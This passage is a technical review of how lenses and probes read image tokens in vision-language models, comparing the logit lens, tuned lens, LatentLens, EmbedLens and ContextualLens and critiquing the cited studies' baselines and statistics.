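I'm not sure the drop from 23.7 to 6.5 percent means that the lens works much less well outside the LLaVA family. Neo and colleagues describe the LLaVA figure as a share of object patches and the Qwen figure as a share of "the visual tokens". They say they followed the same methodology, so the two figures probably have the same denominator. But if the Qwen figure covers all image tokens, Qwen would score higher than LLaVA on object patches. They describe the objects as about half the width and a third of the height of the image, or a sixth of its area. The highest possible score would then be about 17 percent, and 6.5 percent would correspond to 39 percent of the object's patches.

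Unlike LLaVA, Qwen2-VL gave some correct class words even in early layers. Neo and colleagues suggest that this may be because its "cross-attention adapter" gives a better initial mapping than LLaVA's MLP, but they seem to have confused Qwen2-VL with its predecessor. *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (2024) says the first Qwen-VL used a cross-attention module to reduce the number of image tokens. Qwen2-VL replaced it with an MLP that merges each 2 × 2 block of patches into one token, according to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026), which cites the Qwen team's report, *Qwen2-VL* (2024).

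Both models have MLP projectors, so the early matches need another explanation. Training may be the reason, since Qwen2-VL's developers also trained the vision encoder and the language model, and used far more data than LLaVA's did. Another possible reason is weight sharing. Some small language models use the same matrix for the input embeddings and the unembedding, so a projector output close to the embedding of "dog" would decode as "dog" straight away. Neo and colleagues' results don't show which explanation is right. Two models, one with a low score, are also weak evidence for their suggestion that the pattern is a general property of models with adapters.

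### Subwords, other languages and stray numbers

Many decoded tokens are fragments of words, which Neo and colleagues say they completed with "an educated guess". "Diam" on a sweater is probably the start of "diamond", but it could also begin "diameter", and the guess depends on having seen the picture. Completing the fragments this way makes the examples a little more persuasive than the lens output alone.

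Some image positions decode to words in languages other than English. In a picture of a switch, several positions decoded to the Chinese and Korean words for "year" and "month". Neo and colleagues found this surprising because Wendler and colleagues (2024) had found that intermediate states in Llama models tended to decode to English even when the text was in another language. A fixed list of English class names misses such cases, and a reader who doesn't know the languages may take them for noise.

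Numbers decoded from image positions are harder to interpret. In a picture of several apples, background patches decoded to numbers, possibly the count of apples. When Neo and colleagues replaced those tokens with an average image token, the model's description stayed the same and the numbers still appeared in the lens. The average token contains nothing specific to the picture, so the numbers must have come either from other positions through attention or from the model's default response to the average token. Neo and colleagues call them possible artefacts of the language model's processing.

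### Noise in early layers and punctuation in late ones

Krojer and colleagues applied the lens to their nine combinations of vision encoder and frozen language model. In the lower layers, GPT-5 judged fewer than 25 percent of image tokens interpretable in every combination. At layers 24 and 30, the share rose to between 60 and 80 percent for the three combinations with OLMo. But three others, LLaMA3 with DINOv2 or SigLIP and Qwen2 with SigLIP, showed no such rise. Averaged over layers, the figures ranged from 34.3 percent for OLMo with CLIP to 7.1 percent for LLaMA3 with SigLIP. (GPT-5 accepted looser matches than Neo and colleagues did, so these percentages are not comparable with theirs.)

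The usual explanation for noisy output at early layers is that the unembedding matrix fits only the final layer. An earlier hidden state may hold the same information along other directions, which later layers convert into ones that fit the matrix. The lens then returns whatever vocabulary items score highest. Krojer and colleagues report punctuation, word fragments, unrelated Chinese tokens and items that can't be displayed. Higher-scoring words were not reliably more sensible. The tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer, did not fix the problem in their tests.

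An uninformative reading therefore can't show that the information is missing. This matters for studies that use the lens to measure what a model has computed. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) uses it to trace how a vision encoder recognises objects. The study deletes all encoder layers after a chosen one, passes the result through the rest of the model, and decodes the image positions with the lens. If "dog" appears only when the encoder keeps most of its layers, the encoder may recognise the dog late, or the projector may translate the other layers badly because it was trained on the output of one particular layer.

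*When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) found a different problem in late layers. Patches at layers 26 to 28 often decoded to tokens such as ",", "a" and "in". The paper attributes this to a component of the hidden states that reflects general properties of text. After the researchers removed that component, the same patches decoded to words that matched the picture, such as "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck".

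In the toy example, this happens if a late layer adds 6 to the third coordinate of every hidden state. The image token changes from (7, 1, 5) to (7, 1, 11), and the lens now returns "the", although the part that supports "dog" is unchanged. Setting the third coordinate to zero brings "dog" back. Removing the component that favours function words will necessarily make content words more common, so a change from "in" to some noun would prove little by itself. The nouns must also fit their patches, and a few examples can't show how often they do.

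### Next words mistaken for content

Another kind of error is that the lens can return a likely next word instead of the content. The clearest case is the printed word "couch", which decoded to "potato". This can happen because image tokens pass through the same layers that prepare next-word predictions at text positions. Krojer and colleagues also found positions where the lens returned the word that actually came next in the printed text, such as "Tomato". This is possible even though the causal mask hides later patches, because the vision encoder has already mixed information from the whole picture.

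The problem is hard to see in ordinary photographs. If a patch on a dog decodes to "dog", the hidden state may represent the dog or predict "dog" as a likely next word. These produce different outputs only when the content and its likely continuation are different words, as with "couch" and "potato".

The confusion can make a percentage too low or too high. Neo and colleagues' exact match would reject "potato" on a picture of a couch, although the hidden state may well represent the couch. A judge that accepts related words could make the opposite mistake. If a patch on a fire decoded to "truck" because "fire truck" is a common phrase, and a fire engine appeared elsewhere in the picture, the judge might credit the lens with finding the fire engine.

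It is unclear how common this is in photographs. Krojer and colleagues' examples are all of printed text and use one model combination, OLMo and CLIP. Printed text probably makes continuations especially likely, because its image tokens are close to the hidden states of the same words in real sentences. A better test would use photographs of objects whose names have one dominant continuation, and count how often the lens returns the name and how often it returns the continuation.

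### Training a model so that the lens reads better

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki treat poor lens readings as something to fix. They argue that image tokens lose their connection to their own patches as they pass through the language model, because ordinary training gives them so little direct signal. Their remedy is an extra term in the training loss, the Logit Lens Loss. For a word *v*, such as "cat", and an image with a box drawn around the cat, it is

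$$\mathcal{L}_{LLL} = \frac{1}{|P'|}\sum_{s\in P'} -\log p(v\mid h_L(s)) \;+\; \frac{1}{|P\setminus P'|}\sum_{s\in P\setminus P'} -\log\big(1-p(v\mid h_L(s))\big)$$

*P* is the set of all image positions, *P′* is the set of those that overlap the box, and *p* is the probability the lens gives *v* at the final layer. The first sum is small when the lens gives "cat" a high probability inside the box, and the second is small when that probability is low outside it. A patch inside the box with a probability of 0.5 contributes 0.69 before averaging, and one with 0.9 contributes 0.11. If a description has several content words, as in "a woman in a blue shirt", the researchers apply the loss to each word and average the results.

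They add half of this loss to the usual loss on the answer. During fine-tuning, they freeze the vision encoder and the unembedding matrix, and train the projector and small matrices added to the language model's layers. Freezing the unembedding matrix keeps the lens the same, so any improvement must come from the hidden states.

To test the heat maps, the researchers turned them into masks by keeping every patch whose value was above the image's average. They compared these masks with human-drawn outlines of the described object in the RefCOCO datasets. The score is the area covered by both mask and outline, as a percentage of the area covered by either. They also used POPE, a test that asks whether a named object is in the picture, and VQAv2, a general set of questions about images.

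| Model | Fine-tuning | Lens masks, RefCOCO (%) | Lens masks, RefCOCOg (%) | POPE (%) | VQAv2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | none | 59.4 | 49.5 | 86.2 | 78.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | answers only | 61.2 | 51.1 | 90.0 | 78.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | answers and lens | 67.8 | 60.2 | 92.4 | 79.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | none | 63.2 | 53.2 | 86.8 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | answers only | 65.1 | 54.5 | 90.5 | 80.6 |
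| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | answers and lens | 71.2 | 65.9 | 93.9 | 80.9 |

The masks improved a lot, answers about whether objects are present improved somewhat, and general question answering hardly changed. The models also got better at pointing to the centre of an object in new images with object categories absent from the training data. LLaVA-1.5's median error fell from 13.60 to 9.21 pixels, compared with 12.95 after ordinary fine-tuning.

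The table also conflicts with one of the paper's motivations, because masks from the original Qwen2.5-VL score higher than those from the original LLaVA-1.5 on both datasets. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki say that lens maps often work poorly on models newer than LLaVA, such as Qwen2.5-VL, and show some unconvincing examples.

### Does a trained lens still count as evidence?

Neo and colleagues' readings were informative because the model had not been trained to produce them. After training with the Logit Lens Loss, a patch on a cat decodes to "cat" because the researchers rewarded that result, so the reading can no longer support the claim that vision-language models naturally represent images in terms of their vocabulary. However, the new model's masks are good on images outside the training set, which shows that its final hidden states hold the object's identity and location in a form that the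 unembedding matrix can decode.

The model may not use that information to answer. The loss applies to the final layer, where image states have no effect on the answer. It can still change behaviour, because its gradient also alters weights in earlier layers, which produce the states the answer depends on. But changes to the last layer alone could also reduce the loss somewhat, which would improve the map without changing the image information the answer depends on.

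Esmaeilkhani and Latecki's results show that a model's answers can improve without better logit lens maps. They measured how much stronger the lens score for an object was inside its box than across the whole image. Ordinary fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on POPE from 86.8 to 90.5 percent without raising this ratio. Adding the lens loss tripled the ratio and raised accuracy by another 3.4 points. This further gain may not come from the lens, since the added loss also trains the model on where each object is, information that yes-or-no answers don't provide. A fair control would train the model on the same boxes through a separate classifier on the image tokens. If accuracy rose just as much, the gain would not be due to alignment with the vocabulary.

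The researchers call the new maps more "faithful" explanations. In interpretability, a faithful explanation normally reflects how the model reached its answer, but the masks and the ratio measure agreement with human annotations. Testing faithfulness would require altering the image tokens where the map is bright and checking whether the answer changes more than it does when tokens elsewhere are altered.

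A lens reading is more informative when the lens was not used in training. In *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently*, Hu, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained a small module that adjusts LLaVA-1.5-7B's image tokens so that the frozen model recognises rare objects in driving scenes. They trained it to produce correct answers while keeping the adjustments small. The adjusted tokens alone raised the model's score on these scenes from 46.5 to 70.2 out of 100, with a GPT model as the judge. When the researchers applied the logit lens to the patches on a bus, "bus" came out more strongly than in the original model. Since the module was not trained to improve lens readings, this is some evidence that better recognition and better readings go together. However, it is only one example, and the stronger "bus" reading may come partly from the written class descriptions that the module uses.

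## Can other lenses read image tokens that the logit lens cannot?

When the logit lens returns only punctuation and word fragments at an image position, the hidden state may hold nothing that words can describe, or the unembedding matrix may be the wrong thing to compare it with. One way to find out which is to compare the same hidden state with something else.

### The parts of a lens

Krojer and colleagues write the common recipe for lenses as follows, with a description $d_j$ for each reference vector $r_j$, a similarity function *f* and a hidden state *h*:

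$$s_j = f(h, r_j), \qquad \text{output} = \{\,d_j : s_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ highest scores}\,\}$$

| Lens | Reference vectors | Similarity | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Columns of the unembedding matrix | Inner product | Vocabulary items |
| Tuned lens | The same, after a learned correction to *h* | Inner product | Vocabulary items |
| Embedding lens | Rows of the input embedding matrix | Cosine | Vocabulary items |
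| LatentLens | Stored hidden states of words in captions | Cosine | Captions, each with one word marked |

Changing the similarity function can change the output even when the reference vectors stay the same. Suppose *h* is (2, 1), the reference vector for "dog" is (1, 0.5) and the one for "the" is (3, 0). With the inner product, "the" ranks first, at 6 to 2.5, because its vector is longer. Cosine similarity ignores length, so "dog" ranks first, at 1.0 to 0.89, because its vector points in the same direction as *h*.

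Krojer and colleagues see two limits in the logit lens and the embedding lens. Both lenses return only single vocabulary items, which are often fragments of words, and use the same reference vectors for every layer, although hidden states change from layer to layer.

### Correcting the hidden state first

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced for text in 2023, addresses the second limit. It keeps the unembedding matrix but learns a matrix *W* and a vector *b* for each layer, which adjust the hidden state before decoding:

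$$\hat{h} = h + Wh + b, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{final}\,\|\,q_{lens}\big)$$

Here $p_{final}$ is the model's own output distribution at that position, and $q_{lens}$ is the distribution the lens produces from the earlier layer. The KL divergence measures how far $q_{lens}$ is from $p_{final}$. *W* starts at zero, so the tuned lens begins as an ordinary logit lens.

Krojer and colleagues trained these corrections on about 1.15 million image tokens from 2,000 images. Of their nine combinations of vision encoder and frozen language model, they tested the three on which the logit lens did worst and the one on which it did best. The table gives the percentage of image tokens that GPT-5 judged interpretable, averaged over layers, and the quality of each model's captions.

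| Model | Logit lens (%) | Tuned lens (%) | LatentLens (%) | Caption quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B with SigLIP | 7.1 | 8.9 | 62.3 | 6.95 |
| LLaMA3-8B with DINOv2 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 77.4 | 4.46 |
| Qwen2-7B with SigLIP | 10.8 | 7.4 | 74.3 | 6.77 |
| OLMo-7B with CLIP | 34.3 | 25.2 | 72.3 | 6.60 |

The tuned lens scored lower than the logit lens on three of the four models. With OLMo and CLIP, it improved the readings in early layers, but from layer 24 onwards the percentage fell by 31 to 44 points.

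This may be because the tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output at an image position. A perfect tuned lens would reproduce that output at every layer, including any punctuation and likely next words.

### How LatentLens works

LatentLens replaces the reference vectors altogether. Krojer and colleagues took 2.99 million captions from Visual Genome, a dataset in which people described regions of photographs in short phrases, such as "multiple cows standing in a field". They ran each caption through the language model without any image and stored the hidden states of its word pieces at layers 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 24 and two near the end.

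To save memory, they kept at most 20 randomly chosen states per vocabulary item at each layer. The captions contained 26,862 different items, so this limit allows about 4.3 million vectors over the eight layers. They kept about 2.5 million, presumably because many items occur fewer than 20 times.

To read an image token, the lens computes the token's cosine similarity with every stored vector and returns the captions that the five closest vectors came from, with the matching word marked in each. These vectors may come from a different layer than the image token. For image tokens in the earliest layers, they mostly come from the language model's middle layers.

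In one example, an image token on a building matched "stories" in "building with many stories". The embedding lens has only one vector for "stories", whether the word refers to floors or to tales. A stored hidden state can differ between the two senses because it also depends on the words before "stories". The causal mask prevents it from depending on the words after. In the caption "the stories of a tall building", for example, "stories" would have the same stored state as in any other caption that began with "the stories".

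The words before the marked word often improve the description. For 50 randomly chosen image tokens whose top result GPT-5 had accepted, the researchers compared the marked word alone with the word in its context. They found the context helpful in 64 percent of cases, neutral in 28 percent and misleading in 8 percent.

The method needs more time and storage than the other lenses. Preparing the stored states takes about 13 hours for each language model and 26 gigabytes of storage, but reading all the tokens of an image then takes about 29 milliseconds.

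### How much more it reads

Krojer and colleagues found that LatentLens made most image tokens interpretable at every layer across their nine combinations. The share was usually between 60 and 85 percent, and was lowest, at around 53 percent, in the final layer of some models with OLMo.

The embedding lens's results varied much more with the language model. It made 34 to 62 percent of image tokens interpretable with OLMo, 20 to 50 percent with LLaMA3, and fewer than 20 percent with Qwen2. The common assumption that projector outputs are meaningless when compared with word embeddings is therefore wrong for OLMo and roughly right for Qwen2. Krojer and colleagues write that they had shared this assumption and should have tested it on several models from the start.

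The researchers also applied the lenses to six publicly available models. Across all 15 models, they report averages of 68 percent for LatentLens, 32 percent for the embedding lens and 24 percent for the logit lens. These figures come from the version published at the 2026 ICML conference. Earlier versions give different averages, partly because Krojer and colleagues added five of the models after reviewers asked for more.

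LatentLens's advantage over the logit lens varies by layer and model, which the averages don't show. LatentLens adds most in the early layers of every model, and at all depths in the models where the logit lens never works. It adds little in the late layers of the OLMo models, where the logit lens already works well.

One of the randomly chosen examples in the appendix shows the difference at layer 0 of OLMo with SigLIP. For one image token, LatentLens returned phrases about swirling grass, white swirls and a cat's frizzy tail. The embedding lens returned "hairy", "Skinny" and "flashy", while the logit lens returned "cir", "faucet" and "rawn". Here the embedding lens's words described much the same content as LatentLens's phrases, in less detail.

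### What counts as interpretable

For each model and layer, the percentages are based on 100 image tokens from 100 images. A result of 70 percent at a single layer therefore has a margin of error of about nine points. The differences between lenses are much larger than that, but small differences between layers may be due to chance.

GPT-5 received the image with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours, a close-up of the box, and the five words. It labelled each word it accepted as concrete (visible in the box), abstract (conceptually related) or global (elsewhere in the picture). A patch counted as interpretable if GPT-5 accepted at least one word.

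The abstract category is very broad. The instructions include "anything deemed semantically related to the region or the whole image context", so "traffic" could count as a reading of blank sky above a street.

Most accepted readings were more specific than that. In the nine controlled models and Qwen2-VL, 65 percent were concrete, 19 percent abstract and 16 percent global. If the same proportions held for all 15 models, counting only concrete readings would reduce the 68 percent to about 44 percent. The true figure could be higher, because an image token's five words may include both an abstract word and a concrete one.

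The agreement with human judges, a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

GPT-5 and the human annotators agreed in 84.4 percent of the 1,020 cases ($p_o$) and disagreed in roughly 160. The kappa implies that they would have agreed in about 51 percent of cases by chance ($p_e$).

The researchers did the annotation themselves, using the same criteria as GPT-5. Their agreement with GPT-5 shows that it applies the criteria much as they do, but not that the criteria are strict enough. The kappa also pools all three lenses. Unreadable fragments from the logit lens are easy to reject, so agreement on the ordinary words that LatentLens returns may be lower.

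LatentLens scores also call for caution because, as Krojer and colleagues note, they do not correlate with caption quality. LLaMA3 with DINOv2 has the highest score in the table above but by far the worst captions. DINOv2's image tokens may hold information that the language model does not use, or the score may not reflect errors that ruin a caption.

### The missing chance baseline

If a researcher asked GPT-5 whether the five words for a patch in one photograph fitted a patch in another, some would fit by chance, because the most common words suit many photographs. The most frequent concrete readings were "black", "white", "gray" and "brown", and the most frequent abstract ones were "foreground" and "background".

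Accepting any one of five words makes lucky matches more likely. If a random caption word has a 10 percent chance of being acceptable, and the five words are independent, the chance that at least one is acceptable is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. At 5 percent per word it is 23 percent. In practice the five words are often near-synonyms, so the true rate is lower than these figures.

Krojer and colleagues report no test with shuffled images in the paper or its appendices, so it is unclear how much of the 68 percent reflects a match between an image token and its own patch. Their training experiments with OLMo and CLIP give two rough substitutes for such a test. GPT-5 accepted 11.7 percent after only 100 training steps, and it accepted roughly 38 percent in the model trained on the spatial task, based on generic words such as "upper".

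If *c* is the acceptance rate for image tokens without a real match, and *q* is the share of image tokens with a real match, the reported share is *q* + (1 − *q*)*c*. The reported share for the fully trained model is 72.3 percent, so *q* is about 69 percent if *c* is 11.7 percent, and about 55 percent if *c* is 38 percent. The higher value of *c* is probably too high, since "upper" may correctly describe a patch near the top. A majority of image tokens in this model therefore probably have a real match, but a direct test would be much better than this estimate.

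A baseline matters even more for comparing the lenses. LatentLens can return only words that people used to describe photographs, while the logit lens draws on the whole vocabulary, which includes computer code and many languages. GPT-5 may therefore accept a wrong answer from LatentLens, which is likely to be a word such as "white", more readily than a wrong answer from the logit lens, which may be "UnitOfWork".

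LatentLens also expands word fragments into whole words before passing them to GPT-5. If the closest stored state belongs to the middle of "b-elf-ry", GPT-5 receives "belfry", whereas the logit lens would provide only a fragment. A researcher could measure the benefit of the hidden states alone by restricting the other lenses to vocabulary items that occur in the captions and completing their fragments in the same way.

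These advantages can't account for the whole result. The captions and the judge stayed the same throughout training, but the share of interpretable image tokens rose from 11.7 to 71.3 percent, so the rise must come from changes in the image tokens.

Krojer and colleagues also tested how much the method depends on the number of stored vectors. They averaged the results over three models and layers 0, 8, 16 and 31.

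| Stored vectors used | Interpretable image tokens (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 58.4 |
| 1% | 67.3 |
| 10% | 72.5 |
| 100% | 71.6 |

They conclude that a smaller collection makes the descriptions less precise but rarely makes an image token uninterpretable. The result also shows that the criterion is easy to meet. At 0.1 percent, only about 2,500 vectors remain across all eight layers, and GPT-5 still accepted 58 percent of image tokens. Either image tokens lie near the right general topic, so that even a small collection contains something related, or GPT-5 accepts many common words for almost any picture. Shuffling the images would distinguish between these explanations too.

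The choice of caption collection affects which word best matches an image token more than it affects the percentage of interpretable tokens. For 20 interpretable image tokens, the researchers had GPT-4o write variations on the matching captions and kept those with the highest cosine similarity. In 17 cases they found a closer phrase, such as "grand arched beige building" instead of "a white and black peaked building with a peaked roof". In seven cases a different word became the best match.

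It is still unclear whether the language model uses what LatentLens finds. Krojer and colleagues tried deleting interpretable and uninterpretable image tokens to compare the effects on captions, but some models behaved strangely, and the researchers considered the results too preliminary to publish.

### Counting exact labels instead

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, used a stricter criterion based on the top five words from EmbedLens, their name for the embedding lens. They argue that the logit lens can't distinguish meaning that was already in the projector's output from meaning that came from the language model. Applying the embedding lens at layer 0 avoids this problem, because the language model has not yet changed the image tokens.

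In the early and middle layers of LLaVA-1.5, InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL models, EmbedLens found more of the labelled objects in COCO photographs than the logit lens did. An object counted as found if its label was among the lens's top five words for any image token in the picture.

This measure is lenient in a different way from GPT-5's, because with 576 image tokens and five words each, a label has 2,880 chances to appear. Fan and colleagues therefore also counted how many of the image tokens inside an object's box had the correct label. Only about 2 percent did at layer 0, rising to about 10 percent after layer 7. If an object covers 100 image tokens, 2 percent is two tokens, which is still enough for the object to count as found.

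Krojer and colleagues' average of 32 percent for the same lens doesn't contradict these figures, because GPT-5 could accept "fur", "brown" or "grass" for a patch inside a dog's box. Fan and colleagues accepted only "dog", even though the box also contains background. Neither percentage measures how much information an image token holds.

### Image tokens that carry little

A lens that fails on an image token may have nothing to find. Fan and colleagues grouped the projector's outputs by cosine similarity and found that, in LLaVA-1.5-7B, about 40 percent of them were nearly the same in every picture. They divide these into two kinds:

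- **Sink tokens** are a small set of image tokens that have unusually large norms in CLIP or attract a lot of attention in the language model. EmbedLens labels them with fragments such as "igh" and "jav".
- **Dead tokens** make up about 30 percent of the total. They receive little attention, change little from layer to layer, and mostly match punctuation and parts of words.

They call the remaining 60 percent "alive". They tested these labels by deleting image tokens before the first layer and measuring accuracy on four groups of benchmarks.

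| Image tokens deleted | General questions | Reading text | Locating objects | Hallucination tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 61.1 | 52.7 |
| All sink tokens | 58.6 | 37.2 | 54.1 | 61.3 | 52.8 |
| All dead tokens | 58.7 | 37.1 | 57.7 | 61.2 | 53.7 |
| As many other tokens, at random | 57.2 | 34.3 | 48.5 | 60.2 | 50.1 |

Deleting the dead tokens did no harm and made the model better at locating objects. Deleting the same number of alive tokens lowered every score, so the dead tokens are less useful. But scores on general questions fell by only 1.5 points, which suggests that many alive tokens carry redundant information.

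The sink tokens with large norms in CLIP correspond to Darcet and colleagues' register tokens. Fan and colleagues dispute that these tokens store information about the whole image, because the tokens' averages in two different images had a cosine similarity above 0.99. But a similarity of 0.99 still leaves about 2 percent of the squared length free to vary, and averaging can hide differences between individual tokens, so the deletion test is more convincing, at least for the tasks it covers.

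Dead tokens may explain some of the failures of other lenses. Krojer and colleagues mention that the image tokens they couldn't interpret often shared the same nearest embeddings and lay in unremarkable background regions, which fits the description of dead tokens. Nobody has yet checked whether the two groups are the same. Dead tokens may also occur only in some models, since Fan and colleagues found no such repetitive groups in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 or Qwen3-VL.

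### Comparing image tokens with the model's own answer

A researcher who wants to check a particular answer doesn't need a large collection of captions. Phukan, Divyansh and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Logit Lens*, used the hidden states of the answer itself as the reference. Their method, ContextualLens, averages the hidden states of the answer's *k* tokens at one layer and finds the most similar image token at another:

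$$\text{confidence} = \max_{j}\ \cos\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h_{l_T}(t_i),\ h_{l_I}(p_j)\Big)$$

Here $t_i$ is an answer token, $p_j$ is an image position, and $l_T$ and $l_I$ are the chosen layers. Low confidence suggests a hallucination, because no part of the image resembles the answer.

The logit lens can only check whether the answer's words fit something in the picture. If a model says that a person's hair is green and the person is wearing a green jacket, the logit lens finds "green" in the jacket and the error goes undetected. The hidden state of "green" in the answer also reflects the question about hair, so it may match the jacket's image tokens less well.

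Phukan and colleagues tested this on seven kinds of questions. Their measure was mean average precision, where 1 is a perfect separation of correct from hallucinated answers. The appropriate comparison is with random scores, which often do well simply because one kind of answer is much more common. These are the results for Qwen2-VL-7B:

| Question type | Random | Logit lens | Output probability | ContextualLens |
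|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.604 | 0.636 | 0.710 | 0.752 |
| Attribute | 0.812 | 0.830 | 0.839 | 0.911 |
| Comparison | 0.548 | 0.558 | 0.567 | 0.685 |
| Count | 0.804 | 0.860 | 0.956 | 0.889 |
| Environment | 0.600 | 0.465 | 0.633 | 0.682 |
| Relation | 0.592 | 0.572 | 0.647 | 0.655 |
| Printed text | 0.740 | 0.793 | 0.860 | 0.871 |

ContextualLens beat the logit lens on all seven types here, and on six of seven with a second model, InternLM-XComposer2-VL-7B. It beat the model's own output probability less consistently. With the second model, it did better on three types, tied on one and did worse on three.

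Part of its lead over the logit lens may come from the choice of layers. The researchers chose the best pair of layers for each question type on 250 validation examples, while for the logit lens they took the highest score across all layers. When they chose the layers using the other question types instead, the second model's results changed by at most 0.015, except on printed text, where the score fell from 0.772 to 0.744, below the logit lens's 0.769.

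It is also unclear why the similarity arises. The image tokens may already represent a green jacket much as the language model represents the words "green jacket". Or the answer tokens, which come after the image and attend to it, may resemble certain image tokens because attention copied information from those tokens into them. The method would be useful for catching hallucinations either way, but only the first explanation would support the claim that image tokens are close to text. LatentLens avoids this ambiguity because its reference vectors come from captions that the language model processed without any image.

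ContextualLens did much worse than output probability on counting questions with both models. In one example, Phukan and colleagues compared the answers "3" and "2" to a question about the number of people in a picture. ContextualLens highlighted similar patches for both answers and gave them scores of 0.891 and 0.892. Individual patches can resemble a person without any of them resembling the number of people.

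## What do image tokens hold, and does the model use it?

A lens can miss information that no single word expresses, and it can return words that have no effect on the answer. Suppose LLaVA-1.5 calls a brown dog black. The image tokens may not hold the dog's colour. They may hold it, but it may never reach the position where the model produces its answer, or it may reach that position without affecting the answer. To tell these cases apart, researchers train probes to test whether the colour can be decoded, replace image tokens to find which ones hold it, and block or edit signals inside the model to test whether the answer depends on it.

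### Training a probe and checking it

The simplest probe is logistic regression. For a yes-or-no property, such as whether a patch lies on an animal, it computes a probability from the hidden state *h*:

$$p(\text{yes} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* to fit labelled examples. All patches from one photograph should go into the same set, either training or test. Neighbouring patches have similar vectors, so if a photograph's patches were split between the two sets, a probe could do well on the test set by recognising photographs from its training set.

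A probe's accuracy alone is weak evidence of what the hidden states hold, because a linear probe with 4,096 inputs is very flexible. It can divide 4,097 training examples into any two groups, including random ones, unless the examples line up in a special way. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks to test for this. For example, a researcher could give each kind of object a random label, so that cups and horses count as "yes" while dogs and chairs count as "no", and train the same probe again. If the probe reaches 95 percent on the animal task and 90 percent on the random one, it has probably learned to recognise individual kinds of objects, and the high score is poor evidence that the hidden states mark animals as a group. The difference between the two scores is called the probe's selectivity.

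A probe can also exploit regularities unrelated to the image. *Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) tested for this by replacing the images with plain grey images. The probe then scored at most 31.5 percent on four-way questions, where guessing gives 25 percent.

Even if a probe passes these checks, it doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, the output depends only on the first, and the second is +1 for a brown dog and −1 for a black one. A probe can read the colour perfectly from the second coordinate, but deleting that coordinate doesn't change the output. This can easily happen in a real model, because information from the vision encoder can persist through many layers that never use it.

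### Models that do worse than their own encoders

If the information is there but the model doesn't use it, a direct readout of the vision encoder should beat the model's answers. *Vision language models are blind* argued in 2024 that language models fail to turn visual features into correct answers on very simple visual tasks. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared encoder readouts with the models' answers on six tasks that depend more on vision than on knowledge, such as judging depth and finding matching points in two pictures. The vision-language models did much worse than their encoders, often near chance.

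Fu and colleagues then tested three explanations. One was that the language model degrades the visual information as it passes through the layers, but probes trained on every layer had accuracy similar to the vision encoder's. Another was that the prompts were badly worded. Learning 1, 5 or 10 extra input vectors to act as a better prompt helped a little, with diminishing returns after the first few.

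The remaining explanation was that the language model makes poor use of the visual information. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned the vision encoder, the projector and the language model separately, and fine-tuning the language model helped most. It also made the models less likely to choose the answers they would choose without an image. This shows where training can fix the problem, but the training could be compensating for a weakness elsewhere. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) found similar compensation in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*. They restricted attention in three models built on CLIP, and when the visual features contained less context than usual, the language model largely recovered the lost performance.

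Takishita and colleagues also found that CLIP's features already give the language model semantic information it can readily use. The failures Fu and colleagues found may therefore be specific to tasks that are hard to put into words. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) argues this for shape matching. The models it tested matched named shapes better than unnamed ones, although probes found enough information for both. Teaching a model arbitrary names for new shapes closed much of the gap.

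### How much of the gap is real?

A direct readout often involves an easier task than the one the model performs. To find which of four marked points matches a reference point, a researcher can compare the vectors at the five annotated locations. The model must also find the markers and express the result as a letter.

Zhang tested Qwen3-VL-8B on squiggly shapes that appeared as exact copies in two pictures. The model chose the right copy 41 percent of the time. A readout at the annotated locations scored 100 percent, but this score reflects the input, because the two shapes had identical pixels and the readout did nearly as well on the encoder's output. A fairer probe, which used only the hidden state at the answer position, reached 64 percent.

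A model's preference for certain answer letters could explain part of such a gap between the probe and the model's answers. After Zhang corrected the letter probabilities for this preference, the probe was still 21 points ahead. The gap was 19 points for shapes with familiar names, so Zhang disputes that the lack of a name causes the gap. Naming improved the answers and the probe by about the same amount.

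Zhang then tested whether the output depended on what the probe had found. The probe relied on three directions in the hidden state. Deleting the component along these directions, or making it two or four times as strong, changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Edits at this layer can affect the output, since large edits towards a different letter's output direction changed between 2.8 and 3.8 percent of answers, compared with at most 0.4 percent for random directions. The directions the probe relied on evidently did not determine the answer, though the model could still hold a second copy of the comparison in other directions.

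Photographs gave a different result. When the models had to match corresponding parts of different objects of the same kind, the probe at the answer position did no better than the models' corrected answers. A readout of the image tokens at the annotated locations beat that probe by 14 to 26 points in three models. The image tokens therefore held the information, but little of it reached the answer position.

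Zhang recovered 25 to 28 points on this task by training only the query and key weights of a few attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention sublayer. These weights are about 0.02 percent of the model and determine only where the heads attend. The gain is better evidence than the readout alone that the image tokens held usable information, although training on the task may also have taught the heads which kinds of features to compare.

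### Counting errors where the evidence was present

*Encoded but Unused* tries to estimate how often a model answers wrongly even though its image tokens hold the right answer. The researchers asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in 6,074 photographs. Each question listed the allowed answers, which included 11 colours, 15 materials and 5 shapes.

Their probe, VELens, starts from the logit lens but ignores the top word. For an image token *k* at layer *l*, it takes the rank of the correct answer in the vocabulary and computes the share of competing answers that rank lower:

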